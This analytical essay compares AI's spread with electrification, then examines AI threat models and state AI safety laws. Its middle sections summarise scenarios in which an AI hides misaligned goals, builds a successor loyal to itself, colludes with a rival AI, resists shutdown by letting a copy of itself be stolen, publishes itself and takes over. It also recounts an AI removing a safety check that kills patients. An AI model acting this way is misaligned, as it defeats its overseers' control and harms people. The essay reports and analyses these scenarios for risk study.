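Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish the *invention* of AI methods, such as large language models, from *innovation*, which turns methods into products, and *adoption*, when people and firms decide to use the products. Organisations, laws and business models adapt last and most slowly. A laboratory breakthrough has to go through all these stages before it changes much outside the laboratory.

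Unreliable products are one obstacle to adoption. Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 70% of a firm's tasks. The firm can hand those tasks over if they are always the same ones, but if the failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan reports that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

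Another obstacle is work that AI doesn't speed up. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can vouch for. He says that coding was only about a third of the work to begin with. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the speed-up for the whole job is:

1 ÷ (share of the work not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

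If coding takes a third of the time on a software project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times faster. This assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other two thirds, which looks doubtful over twenty years, since AI can also test software and ask customers what they want.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system builds a better successor. They think the main limits on AI lie outside the technology itself. For example, a new medical treatment often needs ten to fifteen years of trials on thousands of people, and a smarter AI can't simply compute the results.

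Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their position somewhat. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they were wrong to dismiss as a cognitive bias the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while computers became cheaper. AI companies can now release new abilities to everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They think this has probably made AI spread only slightly faster.

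Their view of self-improvement has shifted more. In the 2025 guide, they apply the framework even to self-improving AI, although they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. In July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" some future discontinuity makes AI's effects look very different, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The "unless and until" condition makes his view easier to defend, but the view then applies less to the most alarming scenarios, many of which include such a discontinuity.

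Narayanan also slightly oversimplifies the history when he says that treating electricity as a drop-in replacement for steam "did not work". Many factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved money on coal and kept their shafts for years. If firms use AI in the same way, they could get modest gains quickly and large ones much later.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect institutions to stay the same for long either. They predicted that 2027 would be much like 2025, but Narayanan expects people to have fundamentally reorganised work within a couple of decades, and wonders whether software companies will still be necessary. Both decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on political and other choices that nobody has made yet. Their argument, the leading one for slow change, therefore supports assuming that firms will stay the same for two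 years, but not for twenty.

### Could AI speed up the change itself?

Electric motors couldn't design better motors, redraw floor plans or train foremen, but AI can already do some of the equivalent work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit entire files. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, thinks it may soon be possible to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor.

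*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes the fullest case that this would speed up everything else. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Worldwide, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI companies have been making models about ten times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and adding about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. Together, these trends multiply the amount of AI labour by about 25 each year.

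If AI and human researchers contribute equally at the start, and AI's contribution then grows 25-fold a year, total research effort grows about thirteenfold in one year and more than three hundredfold in two. This leaves out any improvement in how clever each AI researcher is, but it assumes that the trends continue, which depends on companies being able to keep buying chips and power.

Progress would grow more slowly than effort. By the formula above, research as a whole can go ten times faster only if AI speeds up more than 90% of it. If experiments, trials and permits that AI cannot speed up take 20% of the time, research can go at most five times faster, and a century of progress would take at least twenty years. Forethought accepts that expensive or slow experiments would hold back drug development and particle physics much more than mathematics or computer science.

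The share of work that AI can't speed up may also shrink. Researchers with good simulations need fewer experiments and can run the remaining ones at the same time. In *AI Prospects*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to speed up design while more flexible robots speed up production. But in his World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Slow adoption would then slow invention too, as happened with self-driving cars, which took decades.

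The evidence so far is mixed. METR found that Anthropic progressed faster with AI's help, but the models that Epoch AI tested did poorly when they had to invent a training method on their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI. If other companies could do the same, a new firm could staff itself by renting computers, whereas a new cotton mill had to find and train its workers.

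Forethought does not expect institutions to keep up. It imagines the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Governments would have to make the same decisions in a tenth of the time.

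Forethought agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that human institutions change slowly, but disagrees about whether this holds technology back. If Forethought is right, a scenario that covers three years might reasonably assume that legislatures and courts stay the same, because they would not have time to change. It could not assume that they would work as well as they do now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, mocks writers who treat AGI as a magic solvent for human institutions. That criticism doesn't apply to Forethought, which expects institutions to survive but struggle.

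### Going around old organisations

In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler expects AI-based competitors to replace old organisations that won't change. He thinks forecasters notice obstacles but overlook ways around them. For example, AI doesn't have to do a whole job, because a firm can split the job up and automate most of the pieces. A firm can also replace a slow process, such as months of meetings about what a new program should do, with one in which AI systems consult many people at once.

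He adds that bypassing an organisation works best when the organisation has simple dealings with the outside world. A parts supplier is easy to replace because its customers care about what it delivers and very little about how it works inside.

The history of electrification partly supports him. A cotton mill took in bales and sent out yarn or cloth, so it met his condition well, and North Carolina's new mills were quicker to choose electricity than its old ones. The Milken Institute's *Architecture Problem* likewise credits the breakthrough of the 1920s to firms that abandoned multistorey buildings for single-floor plants. But the change in North Carolina took about twenty years, and many old mills converted instead of closing. A new plant also doesn't have to belong to a new firm. An established company can build one next to its old factory, and it could set up an AI-based subsidiary in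 the same way.

Bypassing should be faster where firms have little money tied up in old equipment. In the earlier factory example, a new factory with costs of 93 cents per article could not drive out an old one with costs of $1.00, because 12 cents of that dollar was for buildings and machines that nobody else would buy. A bookkeeping firm might also have costs of $1.00 per unit of work, but with only 2 cents tied up in this way. It would have to close if the price stayed below 98 cents, so a rival with costs of 93 cents could take its customers. These numbers are invented, but wages are the main cost in many office businesses, which are the ones AI affects most directly.

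Many organisations have other protection, such as a licence, a long contract, or customers who trust them. Some can't be bypassed at all, because nobody can open a competing tax office or supreme court. Drexler's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that ordinary firms will stay the same over ten years, but a much weaker reason not to assume this about the state.

He also expects AI to help companies avoid regulation, partly by moving work to places with looser rules. Electricity holding companies escaped the state commissions without AI, and Congress did not regulate them until 1935. That example supports his claim that firms can get around rules quickly, but also shows that a government may eventually respond with much stricter ones.

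### Differences that speed AI up or slow it down

The table gives a rough judgement of how some other differences affect AI, compared with electricity.

| Difference | Spread of the technology | Change in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies at once | Faster | Slightly faster |
| AI can pursue goals | Faster where people trust it | Unknown |
| Armed forces compete for it | Faster | Faster, mainly in government |
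| A few firms supply it worldwide | Faster | Could go either way |
| It enters a heavily regulated economy | Slower | Slower |

The table omits the need for chips and power stations because this need makes AI more like electricity. A company can copy a model in minutes, but every copy needs computing power to run. If a million firms each want an agent, someone has to build data centres and supply them with power, much as utilities had to build generating stations before mills could switch to electricity. Easy copying helps most with occasional use, which needs little computing per person, and least with replacing entire departments.

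Software also does little to settle arguments inside an organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. More copies of a better system would not help much, because the hard part is getting everyone to switch.

AI's ability to pursue goals is the hardest difference to judge. A manager can tell an AI agent to find new customers and let it choose the steps, so it might fill a job that no motor could. It might also take steps that its owner would have forbidden. The history of electrification has no example of a machine working against the person who installed it, so we can't use that history to predict how firms or courts would respond.

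Drexler thinks this difference is avoidable. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that capable AI does not need long-term goals of its own. People could have some systems propose plans and others criticise them, each with a limited task, and then choose between the plans themselves. Large organisations already work like this. If developers build AI this way, the comparison with electricity becomes more useful. But nothing forces them to, and a company that lets one agent run a whole project may save money on supervision.

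Military demand can remove a delay that greatly slowed the electrification of factories. Mill owners bought motors only when they expected to recover the cost, but a government that fears a rival may pay for AI long before it makes economic sense. Secrecy could then keep the results from ordinary firms for years, so armies and intelligence agencies might change first.

Having few suppliers makes change more uniform. A power company could serve only the places its wires reached, while an AI company can improve its product for customers on every continent on the same day. A fault, a price rise or a government order could affect all of them just as quickly. A few manufacturers also dominated the market for generators and motors, but they could not withdraw a motor once a mill had bought it.

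### Nuclear weapons and power looms

Writers on AI policy often prefer a comparison with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Writers who draw this comparison typically point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also acknowledge large differences. Nuclear weapons need physical materials that inspectors can look for, and governments controlled their development from early on, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI has also had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to make countries agree about its danger.

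Nuclear technology led to proposals for new institutions much faster than electricity did. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. By 1946, governments were seriously discussing the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. So a new technology can lead governments to consider radical institutions within a few years, though they may not agree to create them.

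Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ a lot. For example, we learn something by working out why nuclear inspections would not work for software. Her argument is persuasive for policy ideas, but it doesn't help much with predicting timing. If AI and fission differ in who develops them and what they are for, we can infer very little about how long AI will take to change anything from the seven years between the discovery of fission and the bomb.

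The best comparison also depends on the institution. Nuclear weapons transformed military strategy and diplomacy but left most companies and jobs largely unchanged. Electricity rearranged factories and changed who owned and regulated utilities, but it affected relations between states less directly. For scenarios about treaties or armies, the first comparison should probably be with nuclear weapons, and for scenarios about employers or regulators, it should probably be with electricity.

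The first Industrial Revolution may be a better guide than electrification to what happens to workers whom machines replace outright. The IMF (2025) describes weavers who had few other jobs open to them and barely survived on collapsing wages and eighteen-hour days as the power loom took over more of their trade. Electric motors mostly changed work that was already mechanized. The IMF also notes that industrial revolutions bring the "invention of a method of invention", a new way of making discoveries. If AI automates research, it would fit that description better than the electric motor does.

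Narayanan and Kapoor use the start of the Industrial Revolution to defend their refusal to look far ahead. They say people at that time could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. This is reasonable, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that today's institutions will still exist.

### What can a few cases show?

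The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting from a short record. If something has happened in all *n* previous cases, the chance that it happens in the next is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If we count steam, electricity and computers as three general-purpose technologies that took decades to have their full effect, the rule gives AI a four in five chance of doing the same.

The four-in-five figure assumes that AI belongs with the other three cases, which is what people disagree about. If there is a 60% chance that it does, and slow and fast effects are equally likely if it doesn't, the chance of slow effects is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. Two people who accept the same history can reach quite different answers by replacing the 60% with their own estimates, and more research on factories would not settle which of them is right. Four in five is itself a generous estimate,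 because the three cases are not independent.

Knowing why past changes were slow is more useful than counting how many were slow. Old buildings, scarce power and unsuitable machines slowed the electrification of factories. The nearest equivalents for AI are outdated software and records, scarce chips, and agents too unreliable to work unsupervised. A forecaster can check each firm for these problems. A new company with clean records, enough computing power and work that is easy to verify has none of them, so the forty years that factories are said to have taken is no reason to expect a long delay at such a company.

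## Which AI threat models depend on institutions staying as they are?

Slow institutional change makes some accounts of AI danger more convincing and others less so, depending on how soon the harm comes and which institutions the account assumes will stay the same. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a company that hands its research over to AI and loses control of the AI. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes a more general argument about AI systems that gain power against people's wishes. Other writers fear that small groups will use AI to build weapons, or that a few executives or officials will use it to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose control without any attack or coup, because institutions would stop needing them.

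These five threat models start from different assumptions:

| Threat model | Who owns the best AI | Rivals | The state | Workers and voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A private company, jointly managed with government from October 2027 | One American leader, one Chinese follower | Works much as now until 2028 | Needed until 2028 |
| Carlsmith | Not specified | Several, probably competing | May fail to correct mistakes | Not specified |
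| Misuse by small groups | Companies that keep it on their own servers | Few | Police and health services work as now | Still needed |
| Seizure of power | A few executives and officials | One merged project | Elections and courts continue | No longer needed to keep a ruler in power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms and states, much as now | Many, all competing | Keeps its form but serves people less | Needed less and less |

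Of the four questions for any fixed institution, the most useful here is whether the conclusion would change without it.

### AI 2027 and its nine critical months

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By March 2027 its AI can do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain uses the AI to speed up its research, and by September it has a system called Agent-4 that is better than any human at AI research. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for results that look good, so it develops goals of its own and hides them. Safety researchers find warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese company only two months behind.

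In the "race" ending, which the authors found most plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and senior officials soon depend on the successor's advice. In 2028 the successor directs the construction of robot factories and secretly agrees with its Chinese counterpart to support each other against people. In 2029 a public deal between the two countries replaces both systems with a new AI that the two systems designed together, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer system.

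Institutions change a lot in this story. China nationalises its AI research in 2026, both countries waive ordinary regulations for the robot factories in 2028, and by 2029 most people live on a universal basic income. But until the committee's vote, American institutions look much as they do today. A private company owns the leading AI, the President decides against nationalising it, and Congress issues subpoenas but passes no law that would stop it.

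This assumption is reasonable because the outcome is decided within nine months. AI 2027 has programming automated in March 2027 and describes December as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. If an institution has an even chance of changing within 25 years, as in the earlier illustration, it has a 2% chance of changing in nine months. If AI makes change five times faster, the chance is still only 10%. Even Wisconsin's utility law took years to spread to other states. In nine months, change is most likely to come from people who already have the authority to act, such as a president or a board, and the outcome in AI 2027 depends on a decision by such people.

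The assumption that institutions stay the same is weaker if the transition takes longer. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the median time from automated programming to superintelligence at two years, but thought there was about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. Over ten years, the chance that an institution changes is 24% at the slow pace and 75% at the fast one. Lifland said slower transitions feel less pressing because people could do something about them later, but this reasoning relies on institutions responding.

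*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, checks their earlier forecasts and estimates that AI progress has run at 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. They think their section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China does not seem to have merged its AI projects as the story predicted. This pattern resembles Wise's finding that people predict technology better than its social effects, although one missed forecast is weak evidence.

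They also clarified that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their published material implied the opposite. The dates therefore reflect what they think is technically possible, and a reader who expects governments to slow AI development has reason to expect later dates.

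### The story with three close rivals

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a clear lead over other American companies. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld retells the story with two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and his colleagues work, published the retelling.

The early steps hardly change. AI still speeds up research, China still steals a model, and OpenBrain still ends up with an Agent-4 that works against it. But the companies need customers and investors, so they sell their best systems sooner. A hospital uses a NeuroMorph system to update its medication software. The system removes a safety check, and four patients die. Congress then requires companies to hand over their most advanced models for government testing. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks,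 the public and the government are already alarmed, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later publishes itself online and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. After a brief military crisis, the American, Chinese and rogue AIs agree to divide up outer space. People survive and keep the Earth, but lose three quarters of the resources they might have had in space.

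Veld's story turns out much better than the race ending, but we can't credit the extra companies with all of the improvement. He also made Agent-4 resist being shut down, made AI somewhat easier to control and more persuasive, and made the American government more competent. He says the final agreement could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and that he let it hold largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in his team's role-playing exercises.

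Having more companies could raise or lower the danger. Suppose each company independently has a 40% chance of building an *aligned* AI, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

| | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned AI | 40% | 78% |
| At least one misaligned AI | 60% | 94% |

Adding two companies cuts the risk from 60% to 22% if a single aligned AI can protect everyone, but raises it from 60% to 94% if a single misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and the difference would be smaller if the companies used similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. Lifland told AXRP that he was quite unsure how closely the results at different companies would match.

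He also expected that, with close competition, the public would see new AI abilities sooner and several companies could act as a check on one another. But each company would have more reason to hurry, and a government that favoured one might help it crush the rest.

### The story with early nationalisation

In February 2027 of the original story, someone at a White House meeting suggests nationalising OpenBrain. The President's advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security requirements. He could instead have nationalised OpenBrain and given it the other American companies' computing power. In the slowdown ending, a similar merger in November raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

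The merger would probably bring superhuman AI sooner, because a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main limit on OpenBrain's research, though months of disruption could cancel out some of the gain. China would probably still steal a model, since its spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and the theft takes place that same month. Agent-4 would still become misaligned, because its goals come from its training and a new owner would not change them without changing the training.

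The biggest difference would be that the public learned less. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's military contract introduces security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to outsiders. A government-owned project would probably also prosecute leakers. Without the leaked memo, there might be no public outcry and no committee, and the decision could fall to the President and a few advisers. They would hear the same argument for carrying on, that China is two months behind.

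Nationalisation would remove the pressure from American competitors, but that pressure matters little to a company so far ahead of them. The takeover could therefore still happen, and might even become more likely.

| Step in the race ending | With three close rivals | With OpenBrain nationalised in February |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Still follows | Still follows, perhaps faster |
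| China steals a model | Still follows | Probably still follows |
| The best AI stays secret for months | Less likely | More likely |
| Agent-4 becomes misaligned | Still follows | Still follows |
| The public learns of the warning signs | Still follows | Less likely |
| Leaders keep using Agent-4 | Less likely | Unclear |
| Officials come to depend on AI | Still follows, with several AIs | Still follows, perhaps sooner |
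| AI takes over | Unclear | Follows if leaders keep using Agent-4 |

If we make both changes, the result depends on their timing. Veld has the President force a merger in November, after tests have suggested that Elaris's AI is more trustworthy, so Elaris gets most of OpenBrain's computing power. In February, nobody has run such tests and OpenBrain is a month ahead, so the government would probably build the merged project around OpenBrain. That would lose the main advantage of having several companies, which is that one of them might have built a safer system.

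Both changes affect who knows about the danger and who can respond to it, but not how Agent-4 acquires its goals. If misalignment is as likely as AI 2027 suggests, the threat remains under many different arrangements of companies and governments. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align has reason to doubt the scenario regardless of who owns OpenBrain.

### Why a concrete story has to fix something

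The authors accept that their story describes one of many possible futures. They wrote it in detail because they found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague", and because details let readers point to the step where they disagree. They compare predicting the strategy of an AI cleverer than themselves to predicting a better chess player's moves, but they thought the project would lose most of its value if they said only that such an AI would find some way to win.

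Lifland has given a more specific reason why the story has a single leading company. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but showing a closer race would have meant revising the whole story. He now expects a close race and thinks they could have foreseen it if they had realised that computing power would be spread among several companies.

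He also pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step will produce a future that is too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen. But over the 32 months from the story's publication to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 62%. The same problem applies to institutions, because "no change this month" is nearly always the best guess but becomes a poor one when repeated for years. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more surprises.

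These replies justify holding things fixed in a story, but some claims about the results go further. Veld suggests that events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because the speed of the final transition matters more than its date. That may be true of the AI, but a transition starting in 2035 would give institutions eight more years to change first. In the earlier illustration, the chance of change over eight years is 20% at the slow pace and 67% at the fast one. The company, the President's powers and public opinion might all have changed before the story began.

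Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagined far more institutional change when they wrote about a longer period. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence by ten years. Kokotajlo said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that by about 2036 in this scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work, a citizens' dividend supports the rest, and new political factions have replaced today's.

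The team presents this as a recommendation, and gives it or something like it a 5 to 20% chance. A reader who commented on the announcement thought it missed an obvious possibility, that the government would take over the AI companies, since they are unpopular and the President already has emergency powers over industry. This is a good objection, especially since the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* uses those same powers.

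A popular scenario can also affect the institutions it describes. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people, including Vice President Vance, have read *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. If officials act on the scenario's warning, their response may make the forecast wrong.

### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith's argument does not tell a story. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power. He divided the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

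1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems do seek power in this way, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
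6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The first and third claims are mainly about technology, and the sixth is mainly about values. The second, fourth and fifth depend on institutions. The second still seems likely to hold if institutions change, because almost any owner would find AI useful. During electrification, American shareholders, British town councils and Soviet planners all wanted large power stations.

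The fourth and fifth claims depend much more on institutions. Suppose that by 2050 governments test every powerful system before anyone can use it, and can quickly switch off a dangerous one. If that cut the fourth probability to 40% and the fifth to 20%, the total would fall to 1.6%. If governments instead became weaker or more reckless, and the two probabilities rose to 80% and 60%, the total would be 9.5%. That is about six times the lower estimate, though the technology is the same in both cases.

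Nearly fifty years separate Carlsmith's report from 2070, so some of these institutions will probably change. Such changes don't undermine his argument the way they would undermine a story set in 2070 with today's regulators, because his probabilities are meant to cover many possible futures, including ones with better or worse governments. He also discusses competition, warning signs and society's ability to correct its mistakes. But a single number doesn't show how much weight he gave each future, so a reader who expects strong regulation can't tell whether his 40% for the fifth claim already allows for it.

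The argument's list of things that would all have to go wrong therefore still applies if institutions change. The 5% estimate is less secure, and it would be more informative to estimate the probabilities of the fourth and fifth claims separately for a few different kinds of government.

### Misuse by small groups

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model to the public in July 2027. Outside testers retrain it on published information about biological weapons and find that it can guide an amateur through designing one. The government believes that terrorists with their own copy would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. But the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, where its safeguards work well, and no terrorist attack takes place.

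The most important institutional assumption here is that the company keeps the model to itself. This assumption could fail within a year or two even if no law or government changed. If another developer publishes a similar model for anyone to download, users can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Competitors in the story usually catch up within months, so one company's caution may only delay the problem. In Veld's version, Agent-4 publishes itself, and terrorist groups use it to start making viruses.

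The danger also depends on institutions that have little to do with AI. An attacker may need to order genetic material, and the companies that make it can check orders for dangerous sequences. Suppose a thousand people want to carry out an attack and, with AI's help, each has a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding each year. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then about 10%. If supplier checks stopped nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance would fall to about 1%.

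Some of these defences could improve quickly, because a fairly small number of suppliers could change their procedures without reorganising the whole economy. Others, such as hospitals with enough spare beds for an epidemic, would take longer. An attacker could strike as soon as the technology allows, without waiting for these institutions to change. It is therefore sensible to assume that hospitals and police will stay as they are over the next two years. But a twenty-year forecast in which attackers have much better AI and defenders still use today's methods will probably overstate the danger.

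### Seizing power with AI

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes how a few people might use AI to take control of a country or the world. After the President merges the leading American AI companies, a committee of 10 to 20 people, about half executives and half officials, is in charge. Some members fantasise about taking over. They could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, wait for the government and the army to depend on it, and then use it against everyone else.

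Nobody tries, because some committee members have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. The new AI also reasons in plain English that the safety staff can read, which makes a hidden loyalty hard to conceal. As safeguards, the committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the AI's written rules and lets each of them read the others' conversations with it.

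Unlike the earlier threats, this one requires a change in a basic political fact, that rulers have always depended on large numbers of other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and workers can strike. AI that could fight, administer and produce goods would make a ruler much less dependent on them. Electricity never did this, so we can't learn from its history how well existing constitutions would hold up. Kokotajlo similarly thinks nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would help in any political struggle.

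The conclusion also depends on how many separate owners control the best AI. With three independent companies, plotters at one would have to worry about the AI at the other two. Early nationalisation would remove that obstacle and put the AI under a single chain of command headed by the President. Ownership can also change quickly. Samuel Insull's bankers took over his electricity companies within months of the 1931 fall in share prices, and the merger in the story takes only a few weeks. Even in a scenario that lasts two years, the number of owners may not stay the same.

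The story keeps elections and courts, and they help to restrain the committee. Before the 2028 election, its members give both main parties equal access to the AI's campaign advice, partly because they expect a backlash from Congress, the public and the courts if they help only one side. If those institutions grew weaker before 2028, a seizure of power would be easier, so holding them fixed may understate the danger.

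### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas have needed human minds to spread. They argue that if AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, competition will push firms and states to use it, and ordinary people will lose the bargaining power that came with being needed. This scenario doesn't require a plot, a misaligned superintelligence or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

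The losses reinforce one another. Suppose a government collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead of from wages. It has less to fear from unhappy workers and more to fear from unhappy companies, so it writes rules that suit the companies, which then replace more workers. Some oil-rich states already resemble this. They can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and many give citizens little say.

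This threat model allows for more institutional change than the others, even if every law stays the same. A parliament could still meet and hold elections while its decisions mattered less and less to the people who elected it. In the terms Harré borrows from Aoki, the rules of the game survive but the outcome shifts. Long horizons strengthen this argument because slow changes have more time to add up.

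The argument does hold competition fixed, since it assumes that each firm and state will adopt AI because its rivals will, and that no agreement will stop them. It also gives people a rather passive role, which is Jedlička's complaint about such accounts. Kulveit and his co-authors propose responses, including ways to measure human influence, limits on AI's role in important decisions and stronger democratic institutions. But they say much more about what people ought to do than about how likely people are to do it.

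The history of electricity suggests that people respond when institutions fail. Americans created state commissions when city franchises failed, and broke up the holding companies when the commissions could not control them. Both responses came late, but they changed who held power. This is evidence against treating the drift as inevitable.

But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Americans in 1935 still had the kinds of power that AI might take away. Industry needed their labour, the government needed their taxes, and utilities needed their savings. Institutions would have to respond to AI while people still had enough of this power to insist on it. Suppose workers' share of national income starts at 60% and halves every ten years. It would be 42% after five years and 12% after 23 years, the time Congress took to act against holding companies like Insull's.

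Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that people can keep political power after the economy stops depending on their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and have their own reasons to defend pensions. No country has tested whether voting rights would protect a population in which almost nobody worked.

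In *AI 2040*, people keep control even though only 8% of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that things could have gone quite differently without the earlier steps, which include an international agreement, open research and many competing suppliers of AI. He also expects society to change faster than it does now but much more slowly than AI, because people would still think at their usual speed even with AI assistants. If so, the most important new institutions would have to come early. For example, a right to a share of AI profits would be much easier to win while workers could still strike for it.

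## Which governance plans depend on today's firms, states and markets?

Most governance plans in late 2026 suit an industry in which a few well-known companies train very large models and sell access to them. They could fail if the industry's structure changes, much as state electricity commissions lost control of the utilities they supervised once holding companies bought them. Other plans depend more on governments being able to inspect data centres or collect taxes than on any company.

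| Plan | What it leans on | What would remove the support |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | A few private companies with high revenue and very large models | Joint ventures, cheaper training, nationalisation |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Companies releasing their models to customers | Companies keeping their best models internal |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Managers who can afford to keep promises | Close competition, new owners |
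| A treaty on the nuclear model | States able to inspect, and few makers of advanced chips | Cheaper training, more chip makers |
| Taxing or sharing AI profits | Wages to tax, or profits that stay in one place | Falling wages, profits moved abroad |

### State laws for large developers

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect in January 2027. All three define a *frontier developer* as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of its *affiliates*. These are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

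Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Only Illinois requires independent audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which large developers must commission every year from 2028.

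These laws use computing power as a sign of danger and revenue as a sign that a company can afford to comply. Computing power becomes a less reliable sign as training requires less of it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^26 calculations to train in 2026, and better methods halve that number every year. By 2030, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computing power needed to trigger the law. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

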